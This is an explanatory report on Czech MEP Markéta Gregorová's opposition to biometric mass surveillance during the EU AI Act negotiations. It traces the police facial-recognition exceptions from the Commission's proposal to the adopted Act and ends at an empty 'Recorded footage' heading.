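# Markéta Gregorová's opposition to biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act negotiations

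## What was the EU deciding about facial recognition, and what was Markéta Gregorová's part in it?

Markéta Gregorová is a Czech politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2019 for the Czech Pirate Party, which has roots in the digital rights movement. She belongs to Greens/EFA, a parliamentary group of Greens, regionalists and Pirates. Between 2021 and 2024, the European Union wrote its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the first binding law anywhere to regulate AI across all sectors. One of the most disputed questions was whether police could use facial recognition on people in public places. Gregorová supported a ban, and in 2024 she voted against the final law.

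Gregorová did not negotiate the AI Act herself. She focused mainly on trade and foreign policy, and when the Act was proposed she had just finished work on a law governing the export of surveillance technology.

### How live facial recognition works

Suppose the police are looking for a man and expect him to pass through a railway station. A live facial recognition system goes through these steps:

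1. A camera films the entrance hall, and software picks out the faces in each frame. Phones do the same when they draw a rectangle around a face before taking a picture.
2. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a face template (engineers also speak of a feature vector or an embedding). The developers have trained it on a great many photographs, so that two pictures of one person give similar numbers and pictures of different people give numbers further apart.
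3. The police have already loaded a watchlist, a set of photographs of the people they want to find, and the software has made a template from each. It compares the passer-by's template with every template on the list.
4. Each comparison produces a score for how alike the two faces are. The operator has set a threshold, the score above which the system treats two faces as a match.
5. When a score passes the threshold, the system sends an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

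Most of this is in *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), a report commissioned by Greens/EFA. The group had a side in the debate, but the report's technical chapter is standard material. The report oversimplifies one point by describing the search as one for identical vectors. Two photographs of the same person hardly ever produce the same numbers, because the light, the angle and the face itself change. Gikay (2022) writes more accurately that the software estimates how similar two templates are.

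If the operator raises the threshold, the system sends fewer false alerts but misses more of the people on the list. Lowering it has the opposite effect. If 50,000 travellers passed a camera each day and one innocent traveller in a thousand triggered an alert, the police would get fifty false alerts a day, whether or not anyone on the list turned up.

Facial recognition can work with ordinary cameras. Ragazzi and colleagues put the typical surveillance camera at around two megapixels, and they say the "smart" part of the system is the software that processes the image. A city with good digital cameras may therefore need little new hardware to start recognising faces.

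To find one man, the system also has to make a template of everyone else who walks past, even if it deletes those templates moments later. Campaigners such as the civil society coalition Reclaim Your Face call the untargeted use of such systems in public "biometric mass surveillance". Ragazzi and colleagues define the term as ongoing, indiscriminate monitoring of people's biometric or behavioural data in public, at a distance and without prior suspicion of a crime. The term is political and does not appear in the AI Act's list of bans.

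### Identification and verification, live and recorded

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs verification. It compares one face with one stored template, and the owner presents their face on purpose. A camera at a stadium gate that checks every visitor against a list of troublemakers performs identification. It compares each face with many others, and the visitors may not know about it. Identification is harder, and many systems return a list of likely candidates with scores instead of a single answer. It doesn't require names, so a shop can use the same software to spot returning visitors without knowing who they are.

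The argument over the AI Act concerned identifying people at a distance, which the EU calls remote biometric identification (RBI). The term covers more than facial recognition, since software can also try to recognise people by their gait (the way they walk). A Danish court has heard gait evidence, but Ragazzi and colleagues found gait recognition systems more expensive and less accurate than facial recognition.

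RBI systems also differ in timing. Real-time RBI identifies people live, as they pass the camera. In 2017 Brussels Airport acquired four cameras with facial recognition software for the airport police, and the Belgian body that supervises police data later ruled that this use did not meet the conditions for a lawful deployment. Post RBI, also called retrospective identification, uses recorded material. For example, a detective might run a still from a shop's security camera through a police database the day after the shop reports a theft. According to Ragazzi and colleagues, live recognition is the most controversial kind, but European police use retrospective recognition most. A ban on live use alone would therefore not cover the more common practice.

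### What the Commission proposed

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft of the AI Act. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, and Article 5 proposed to prohibit four practices: manipulating people subliminally, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, and police use of real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces.

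The Commission proposed a weaker ban on police RBI than on the other practices on that list. It wanted to prohibit both the sale and the use of systems for the other practices, but only the use of RBI, so companies could still build live facial recognition and sell it to police forces. An official presentation in the files of the Council of the European Union listed police RBI separately from three "absolute" prohibitions.

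The definitions narrowed the ban further:

- "Real-time" meant that capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. The Commission included short delays, so that police could not escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it gave no figure for how long a significant delay is.
- A "publicly accessible space" meant any physical place open to the public, whoever owns it. Streets, stations, shops and cinemas counted, even with an admission ticket. Homes, offices and factories normally did not, and neither did anything online.
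- "Law enforcement" meant preventing, investigating, detecting and prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences, and guarding against threats to public security.

Even within those limits police could use live recognition where it was strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
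- the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of a suspect or perpetrator of a serious offence.

The exception for suspects was by far the widest because it extended to ordinary criminal investigations. The Commission defined "serious" offences as the 32 kinds for which the European Arrest Warrant has simplified rules, ranging from terrorism and murder to fraud. The offence also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned, so it could qualify even if judges usually imposed much shorter sentences. The Commission conceded in the draft that live recognition would be necessary for some of the 32 offences much more often than for others, and it let member states choose among them in national law.

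A judge or an independent administrative authority also had to authorise each use in advance, after weighing the harm that police wanted to prevent against the effect on everyone's rights. Each use had to be limited in time, place and the persons sought. In an urgent case, police could start first and ask for authorisation during or after the operation. The full ban would apply in each country until it passed its own law allowing the exceptions, though treaty opt-outs exempted Denmark from these rules and Ireland from part of them.

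The Commission left post RBI out of Article 5 and put it among "high-risk" systems, which are legal if they meet certain requirements. An outside body would have to assess the product before sale, the system would have to log each use and the database searched, and two people would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The draft Act did not require police to ask a judge before searching recorded footage, nor did it limit such searches to serious crime.

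The proposed ban did not cover private users either. A supermarket that scanned its customers for known shoplifters would not have broken Article 5, nor would a public authority acting for a purpose other than law enforcement. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, an article in the criminal law journal eucrim, raised the question of why the Commission appeared to trust companies more than the police. The European Commission gave a partial answer in slides for an expert group, where it pointed out that other users must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which already prohibits identifying people by biometric data unless an exception applies. Police come under a separate directive, which allows such processing where it is strictly necessary, so the new ban would have changed more for them. But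 the proposal added no ban on facial recognition in shops, which left the concerns of anyone who thought the GDPR had failed to keep it out unaddressed.

### From proposal to law

The Commission can only propose a law. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, decide on it as equals. In the Parliament, a committee takes charge of the proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and leads its negotiators. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. After the committee votes, all members vote in plenary on a negotiating position. The governments settle their own position in the Council.

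Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a single text, which goes back to both institutions for a final vote. Changes are difficult at that stage because an amendment would reopen the deal, so a member who dislikes one article has to weigh it against the whole law.

For the AI Act two committees shared the work: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), with the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur, and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), with the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache. The main dates come from EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, the official register of the file, and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*:

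- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position.
- 14 June 2023: the Parliament adopts its position in plenary.
- June to December 2023: trilogue meetings, with a provisional deal on 9 December.
- 13 March 2024: the Parliament approves the agreed text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- 21 May 2024: the Council approves it.
- 12 July 2024: the Act appears in the EU's Official Journal, and it enters into force on 1 August.

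### Gregorová's place in the Parliament

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, negotiated the Act for Greens/EFA. Madiega (2021), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, lists them as the group's shadow rapporteurs. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate in the same group, led its campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The week before the proposal came out, 39 members co-signed his open letter asking the Commission for such a ban, according to his press release *Commission's proposal for regulation on AI opens door for biometric mass surveillance*. Gregorová and two other Pirates also commented on the draft in that press release.

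Gregorová sat on other committees. For the 2019–2024 term, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, lists her as a member of the Committee on International Trade and the special committee on foreign interference in EU democracies, and as vice-chair of the delegation to the Euronest Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of parliament from the EU and its eastern neighbours. It does not list her on IMCO or LIBE. Her official European Parliament profile, *Markéta Gregorová*, now includes a substitute's seat on LIBE, but she began working on that committee after the 2024 election, when the Act was already law. During the negotiations she could, like any other member, vote on the Act in plenary, sign letters and amendments, and speak in public.

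She had a much larger part in Regulation (EU) 2021/821, on exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian products that buyers can also use for military purposes or repression. Immenkamp (2017), in *Review of dual-use export controls*, names Gregorová as rapporteur, but the Commission had made its proposal in 2016, and her predecessor, Klaus Buchner, had drafted the position that the Parliament adopted in January 2018. Gregorová led the negotiating team from July 2020, as JURIST's *European Parliament approves limits on surveillance technology exports* (2020) noted, and the negotiators reached a deal that November. The Commission's vice-president, Maroš Šefčovič, credited her and Bernd Lange, the chair of the trade committee, with brokering it. The Parliament adopted the regulation on 25 March 2021 by 642 votes to 37, with 9 abstentions, less than four weeks before the Commission published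 its draft of the AI Act.

The regulation explicitly placed cyber-surveillance technology under export control and made human rights violations a ground for controlling it. Companies must assess the risks of what they sell, governments must report more about the export licences they grant, and the EU can make its own list of controlled technologies without waiting for international agreement. In the European Parliament's *Parliament agrees to new EU export rules on dual use items*, Gregorová said the rules would keep European facial recognition out of the hands of the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian regimes.

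A member of her own group doubted that. According to the European Parliament's *Fuldstændigt Forhandlingsreferat* (2021), the verbatim record of the debate, Manuela Ripa, speaking for Greens/EFA, called the regulation a Pyrrhic victory. Ripa objected that its definition of cyber-surveillance items covered only covert systems, so most surveillance equipment, such as cameras in plain view, would escape it. Lange said in the same debate that facial and emotion recognition were covered. The adopted definition refers to items designed for covert surveillance, which supports Ripa's objection, at least for openly installed cameras. Gregorová herself claimed less in the chamber than in her press statement. She called the reform a stepping stone and said that the new controls would affect only a small share of exports. The controls also applied only to technology leaving the EU and did not limit police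 use of it within the EU.

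## What did Gregorová ask for, and how strong are the arguments?

Gregorová said little in public about facial recognition inside the EU before the final vote on the AI Act. Her record consists mainly of an oral question, two open letters that colleagues organised, and two short comments in Pirate press releases.

### Her questions, letters and comments

The oral question, "Facial recognition and identification in publicly accessible spaces", is probably the earliest item. It is the first of nine listed on the page *Oral questions of Markéta Gregorová* on Parltrack, a website that collects parliamentary data. The page doesn't include the question's date or text. The next two questions concern negotiations, which ended in 2020, on protecting the EU budget against breaches of the rule of law. If the list is in date order, the facial recognition question therefore dates from 2020 or earlier.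 Only a committee, a political group or a twentieth of the Parliament can table an oral question, so a member cannot do it alone. Her name on the question suggests an early interest in the subject but doesn't show what she wanted the EU to do.

In March 2021, 116 MEPs, led by Marcel Kolaja and others, wrote to the Commission asking it to make it possible to ban AI that is incompatible with fundamental rights. *116 MEPs agree* (2021), an article by the digital rights network EDRi, does not list the signatories, so there is no basis for saying that Gregorová signed.

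Her signature does appear on a letter of the following month. On 13 April the press reported on a leaked draft of the AI Act that dated from January. Two days later Patrick Breyer (2021) sent the Commission an open letter with 39 co-signatories, including all three Czech Pirates: Gregorová, Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa. The names ranged from The Left to the far-right Identity and Democracy group. The signatories made four main demands:

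- The Commission should propose a clear ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. The leaked draft only regulated it, and they feared that governments could treat those rules as a legal basis for practices that the GDPR made unlawful.
- It should delete an exemption that let public authorities, and companies working for them, carry out indiscriminate surveillance "in order to safeguard public security". The signatories pointed out that courts had repeatedly struck down bulk data collection that governments had justified in this way.
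- It should reword the draft's ban on indiscriminate surveillance, which covered only systems affecting "all natural persons". No system watches all eight billion people on Earth.
- It should prohibit software that infers people's gender, sexuality, ethnicity, health or disability.

The proposal the Commission published on 21 April included a partial ban on police use of live biometric identification. Reclaim Your Face later counted this as its own success, but the letter came only six days before publication and is very unlikely to have caused the change.

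Gregorová's comment on the proposal was milder than the letter when it appeared in Patrick Breyer's press release that day. She wanted the EU to lead in developing and using AI, and said that governments, militaries and businesses had "no choice but to advance" on it. She thought the law should allow this while strictly enforcing safeguards on the riskiest uses "without possible loopholes". She warned against a "digital mass-surveillance dystopia" like those in authoritarian states, but she did not mention facial recognition or ask for a ban. The demand that such systems "must be fully banned" is in the press release's introduction, which gives the position of the whole Pirate delegation.

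The study that Greens/EFA commissioned sorts participants in the debate into four camps: active promotion, support with safeguards, a moratorium, and an outright ban. Taken alone, Gregorová's comment would fit support with safeguards, but the letter she had signed six days earlier belongs in the camp for an outright ban. She therefore probably counted the police exceptions among the loopholes, as Kolaja explicitly did in the same press release.

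The second letter concerned a resolution on AI in criminal law, drafted by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat. The LIBE committee had added a call for a ban, and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, tabled amendments to remove it. In Patrick Breyer's *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021), dated 4 October, Gregorová and 24 other members asked their colleagues to reject the amendments. They called the EPP's proposed procedural requirements a "fig leaf" and cited the EU's data protection authorities, which had asked for a general ban that June.

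EUobserver's *MEPs back EU facial-recognition ban for police* reports that the amendments failed. The Parliament adopted the non-binding resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It asked the Commission to ban any processing of biometric data for law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", as quoted in Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. But it asked only for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, with an exception for identifying victims of crime, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament calls for ban on automated recognition in public spaces*. A member could therefore vote for the resolution without supporting a permanent ban on every use of the technology.

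Gregorová's next comment came on 14 June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act with a ban on live recognition. In European Pirates' *Historic vote* (2023), she welcomed the Act as "an important starting point for further work" and called for dialogue with governments and the public. She did not mention biometrics, although the press release was about the ban, which Breyer and Peksa both praised. EUobserver's *Markéta Gregorová, 30* (2023) listed her five most important files of the term, which included export controls, cybersecurity and semiconductors but not the AI Act.

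### Reclaim Your Face

The letters repeated much of what Reclaim Your Face was asking for. The campaign's main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign. In its *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021), Reclaim Your Face asked for a law prohibiting "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics" that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. The ban would apply to companies as well as public authorities, and would also cover developing and trialling such systems.

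The initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8% of what it needed. Nearly 30,000 came from Germany. In Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the organisers said they had refused to use targeted advertising on social media, which all six successful initiatives until then had used. They judged the campaign by its political results rather than by the number of signatures. It had grown to 76 organisations, and both of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act had publicly supported a ban. In Czechia, the digital rights group IuRe campaigned against biometric cameras at Prague airport and discussed them with police and politicians at a seminar in the Chamber of Deputies.

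The April letter was close to these demands but more specific about which personal characteristics software should not infer. The October letter was narrower because the resolution dealt with police and courts. Neither letter set out a ban on private use as plainly as the citizens' initiative did, so Gregorová's signatures are weak evidence of her view on, say, facial recognition in supermarkets.

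Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021) welcomed the April letter and another that 35 members sent a day later. The page's list of supporters includes the Czech Pirate Party, Breyer and Kolaja, but not Gregorová.

### False alarms

The October signatories wrote that facial recognition had "false alarm rates of up to 99%". This does not imply that the software was wrong about nearly everyone, because 99% of a system's alerts can be false even if it is right about 99% of the people it scans.

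Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system detects 99% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It gives about 10 correct alerts (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 1,000 false ones (0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9). Of roughly 1,010 alerts, 99% are false. Innocent passers-by outnumber wanted people by about ten thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

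The result depends heavily on that error rate:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0003% | 10 | 0.3 | 3% |

The second row was realistic when the letters went out. The German federal police had tested live recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz*, 2018). The German interior ministry reported that the systems recognised over 80% of the people sought and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the others. At those rates, up to 93% of the alerts in the example would be false. The signatories' figure was high but not absurd, as long as it meant the share of alerts that were false. Greens/EFA's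 *Europäisches Parlament stimmt für Verbot biometrischer Massenüberwachung* misleadingly presented it as "error rates" of up to 99%.

The last row is close to what London's Metropolitan Police reported for September 2024 to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, and officers made 962 arrests after deployments. These are the force's own figures, and they leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed. A threshold high enough to give so few false alerts would miss more wanted people, so the constant 10 in the table's second column is generous. Still, most of the London alerts must have been correct. The best police systems are now reliable enough to be useful, although the claim that the technology was too unreliable was defensible in 2021.

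### Discrimination

False matches affect some groups more than others. The October signatories cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had found some software much less accurate for African American women.

British police ran into the same problem years later. In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the software that forces used to search the Police National Database with recorded images. At one setting, searches for white people produced a false match 0.04% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) records that, a few days later, a member of the House of Lords asked the government whether it now accepted that the algorithm was biased by race and sex. The software performs retrospective searches, so the figures don't directly measure the error rates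 of live cameras. In the London deployments, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, but ten cases are too few to measure a bias.

Supporters of the technology can answer that the remedy for biased software is better software. Police could buy only systems that pass an independent test, set a stricter threshold and publish the results. In a response to a British government consultation, Gikay (2026) notes that bans and moratoriums are common proposals, and writes that effective regulation is necessary for both public safety and people's rights. The case for better software is a good answer to unequal error rates, but a weaker one to the April signatories' worry about software that sorts people by ethnicity or sexuality, because more accurate sorting does more harm.

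### The chilling effect

The April signatories also argued that people who feel constantly watched "cannot freely and courageously stand up for their rights". Lawyers call this a chilling effect. For example, someone might stay away from a demonstration, a mosque or a gay bar if the police could later prove they had been there.

Better software does not weaken this argument and may even strengthen it, since people have more reason to be careful around a system that recognises everyone reliably. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* reports that Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, told a meeting in the Parliament that even error-free systems would be unacceptable to her. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event* reports a related argument by the legal researcher Catherine Jasserand, who considers mass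 surveillance unavoidable with live systems because they process every passer-by's face, however short the watchlist.

The best reply is that safeguards give people less to fear. If a judge must approve each operation, and the system deletes the templates of everyone who is not on the list within seconds, the police learn nothing about an ordinary passer-by. People already walk past many cameras without changing their plans. The signatories offered no measurements of how many people would stay at home.

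This deterrent effect is hard to measure, as the Budapest Pride march of June 2025 showed. The Hungarian government had banned the march, and AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) warned that police might use live facial recognition to enforce the ban. Well over 100,000 people marched anyway, but nobody can count those who stayed away, and the ban itself drew people who might not otherwise have come. The case more clearly weakens the reply about safeguards, which assumes a government that wants to respect them.

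### Public opinion

The April signatories wrote that a ban "is what a majority of citizens want". Their evidence was a March 2021 YouGov survey of ten EU countries, which the Pirates had commissioned. In that survey, 55% of respondents opposed biometric mass surveillance in public spaces, as did 61% of those aged 18 to 34.

Patrick Breyer (2021) quotes a passage from the leaked draft in which Commission officials wrote that a large majority in a public consultation had favoured a ban, new legislation or guidelines, or "other limits". The passage groups these answers together, so it is impossible to tell how many respondents wanted a ban, and people who answer consultations are not representative of the public.

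By contrast, a later IE University survey of more than 3,000 people in ten European countries found that about three quarters supported the use of AI by police and the military, including facial recognition and biometric data for surveillance. Biometric Update covered the findings in *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* (2024). Support reached 84.7% in Romania, while opposition was highest in France, at 32.1%.

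The two results don't strictly contradict each other. The term "mass surveillance" encourages people to answer no, while "police" reminds them of crime, and the Madrid question also combined facial recognition with other uses of AI. People could oppose scanning all passers-by but support using the technology to search for a murderer without contradicting themselves. Most Europeans may hold something like that view, which is closer to a ban with exceptions than to what the signatories proposed.

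### Missing children and terrorist attacks

The case for such exceptions came mainly from the EPP. On the eve of the June 2023 vote, its members argued that live recognition should be allowed for finding missing people, locating suspects in serious crimes and preventing terrorist attacks. In Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'*, the French member Geoffroy Didier accuses the other groups of refusing to use AI to protect children, and his Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers defends the Commission's exceptions as balanced and targeted. Vitanov replied that those who wanted to hide would succeed and innocent people would suffer.

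The October signatories had already disputed the terrorism argument, writing that there was "not a single example" of live biometric surveillance preventing an attack. Breyer repeated the claim in 2023, and neither EPP speaker in Agence Europe's report names a case to refute it. But European police had used live recognition very little, so it had had few chances to prevent an attack, and the statistics would not count attackers who gave up because of the cameras. The claim also leaves out more ordinary uses, such as finding wanted people, which the London arrests show live recognition can do. Jasserand puts the burden of proof on supporters of the technology, arguing that the assessments made for the AI Act had shown neither that it was effective for its purpose nor that police lacked alternatives.

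The missing child is the harder case for supporters of a full ban. Police looking for an abducted girl would gladly check a hundred false alerts to find her, and few passers-by would object to a scan that lasted one afternoon. But police can only run the search if the city already has suitable cameras, software and trained operators, and they could use the same equipment to find a protester just as easily. So whether the exception is safe depends on who governs. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated the Act for her group and signed the April letter, made this point at the meeting where Sippel spoke. She said some EU countries were already working against democratic principles, and live recognition would be a powerful tool in their hands.

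## How did Parliament's ban of June 2023 become a law with exceptions for police?

On 6 December 2022, the EU governments' ministers adopted a text in the Council that kept the Commission's ban on live facial recognition by police but widened the exceptions. In June 2023, the Parliament voted to remove all the exceptions. The final Act falls between these two positions, and on police use it is closer to what the governments wanted.

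### The Council's text and the Czech presidency

The wording in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) differs from the Commission's draft in several places:

- The Commission had allowed live recognition against a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety. The Council struck out "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure.
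- The Commission had limited criminal searches to the 32 kinds of offence on the European Arrest Warrant list. The Council let each country add other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years.
- Police no longer had to be looking for a suspect. They could locate or identify any "natural person" for a criminal investigation, which might include a witness.
- "Real-time" now meant "instantaneously or near instantaneously". The Commission had also counted short delays.
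- The Act would not apply to national security at all.

Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in the digital rights organisation's newsletter *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, also report that the Council excluded border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces" and exempted police from registering their systems in a public EU database. In EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), the campaigner Ella Jakubowska writes that the governments had expanded the exceptions and weakened the safeguards. That is mostly right, but the Council tightened one safeguard. The Commission would have let police in urgent cases request authorisation after an operation ended, whereas the Council required them to request it during the operation.

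The ministers adopted this text under the Czech presidency of the Council, which ran for the second half of 2022. The country holding the six-month rotating presidency chairs most meetings and drafts the compromises. The Pirates were then in the Czech government, and their leader, Ivan Bartoš, was deputy prime minister for digitalisation. In the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022), Bartoš praised the text as a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. He very probably chaired the meeting, since a minister from the presidency country normally does, but the page does not name the chair.

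The leader of Gregorová's party therefore defended a text that allowed what she had asked the Commission to ban. This is awkward for the Pirates, but it is weak evidence of what Bartoš thought about facial recognition, which he did not mention in his statement. A presidency has to find wording that the other governments will accept. Portugal, Slovenia and France had already worked on the file before the Czechs took over and wrote the last four drafts. The member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the final draft to the ministers, although Austria and Germany openly disagreed with the police exceptions, according to Jakubowska.

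### The votes of 14 June 2023

The Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It banned real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces without exception. The Commission and the Council had addressed only police use, but the Parliament's ban would also have applied to others, such as supermarkets and city transport companies.

The Parliament also banned post RBI, with one exception. According to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023), police could search recorded footage to prosecute a serious crime if a judge had authorised the search. The amendments defined "serious" by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which names terrorism, human trafficking, drug and arms trafficking, money laundering, corruption, counterfeiting of means of payment, computer crime and organised crime. The list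 does not include murder or rape, so Parliament's rule was much stricter than the phrase "serious crime" suggests, and probably stricter than many members realised.

Members from all seven political groups had agreed on these bans in committee. The EPP then tabled amendments for the plenary vote, which The European Conservative describes as the breakdown of an agreement not to do so. The amendments would have restored exceptions for missing people, terrorism and suspects subject to a European arrest warrant. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reports that the main amendment failed, with 335 members backing the full ban and 235 opposing it. The EPP also proposed a recital, a passage in a law's preamble that explains its purpose, stating that benefits such as children's safety could outweigh the risks. Parliament rejected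 it by 327 votes to 233. Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators, told reporters it was better to respect pacts because "otherwise, you lose face."

Some of the opposition to the EPP came from its right, including Markus Buchheit of the far-right Alternative for Germany, who compared live facial recognition to surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party. EDRi reported majorities of 38 to 94 members in the separate biometric votes, but Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report a vote of 335 to 235, which would make the largest majority 100. On either count, the ban had a fairly comfortable majority on the main question but a thin one on some details.

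Several members also wanted to ban automated behavioural surveillance, in which software watches for suspicious or unusual conduct, such as someone loitering or a crowd starting to run, without necessarily identifying anyone. France had just legalised a form of it for the 2024 Olympics, and its Constitutional Court had approved the law in May. The Parliament rejected the ban by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions. In the European Pirates' press release, Patrick Breyer regretted the result, while Mikuláš Peksa praised an amendment that banned "the recognition of people's behaviour in public spaces", a description closer to the rejected ban than to what the Parliament had adopted.

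How Gregorová voted on these points is unclear. *Amendments* (2023), a page on the vote-tracking website HowTheyVote.eu, lists almost thirty separate votes on the Act that day without results or names. She most likely voted for the text as a whole, since she publicly welcomed the Act the same day.

### The bargain of December 2023

The trilogue began that evening and ended in December with three days of talks. Spain held the presidency by then and negotiated for the governments. Trilogues are closed, so there is no full public record of the bargaining, but comparing the opening positions with the agreed text shows fairly well who gave way where.

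The governments wanted police to still be able to use live recognition, and several had announced that they would not accept a ban. They largely got what they wanted. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* called the result a departure from the Parliament's full ban. The Parliament's negotiators also gave up their ban on remote biometric identification by companies and most of their restrictions on searching recorded footage, and they accepted the exclusion of national security. They had wanted to ban emotion recognition, software that guesses people's feelings from their faces or voices, for police, border guards, employers and schools. The final ban covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

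In return, the Parliament obtained narrower exceptions for live recognition than the Council had proposed, with more checks on each use. It also kept several bans that the Commission's draft had lacked. The Act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, as the American company Clearview AI did with online photographs. It also bans software that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Gregorová and the other signatories of the April 2021 letter had asked for a similar ban that included gender, health and disability. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) points out that the final ban leaves these out. Police also have an exemption for labelling and filtering biometric data.

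Parliament's negotiators were in a weak position on police use. The EPP, Parliament's largest group, agreed with the governments on the exceptions, and the lead negotiators wanted a deal before the elections of June 2024. If the talks had failed, there would have been no new ban at all. The negotiators might have been able to hold out for more, but they could hardly have kept the June text.

### Live recognition in the adopted Act

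The text that Parliament adopted in March 2024 became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack where the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable;
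- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The negotiators restored the word "imminent" for threats to life, dropped threats to health and infrastructure, and again required a suspect rather than any "natural person". They also returned to a definition of "real-time" that includes short delays. The terrorism exception is looser than the Commission's because a foreseeable attack need not be imminent. A government with a standing terrorist alert could argue that it meets this condition for months. In June 2023, Jakubowska had warned, citing the EU's data protection supervisor, that police routinely use terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance.

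Annex II replaces the 32 kinds of offence with 16. They include terrorism, murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, organised or armed robbery, and trafficking in people, drugs or weapons. The annex drops fraud, corruption, money laundering and computer crime, and countries cannot add other offences. The list still includes some non-violent offences. Jakubowska had mocked the Commission's draft because police could have used it to look for smugglers of exotic plants. They could perhaps still do so if the offence carries a long enough sentence, because "environmental crime" remains on the list.

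A police force that wants to use live recognition has to go through these steps:

1. Its country must have passed a law that allows such use. The law may permit fewer purposes or offences than the Act does. If there is no law, the ban is complete.
2. The force must assess how the system would affect people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Police entries go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.
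3. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use in advance. The authorisation has to limit the time, the place and the people sought to what is strictly necessary.
4. In an urgent case police may start first, but they must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Registration can also wait in an urgent case, though the impact assessment cannot.
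5. During the operation police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, on the basis of the match alone.
6. Afterwards they must notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises the AI Act. The Commission publishes yearly figures based on reports from the national authorities.

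These are real constraints, and the second, fourth and sixth steps are stricter than anything in the Council's text. But the system still processes every other traveller's face, so a judge's approval doesn't resolve the objection of people who oppose that processing itself, as Gregorová did in her letters.

### Recorded footage

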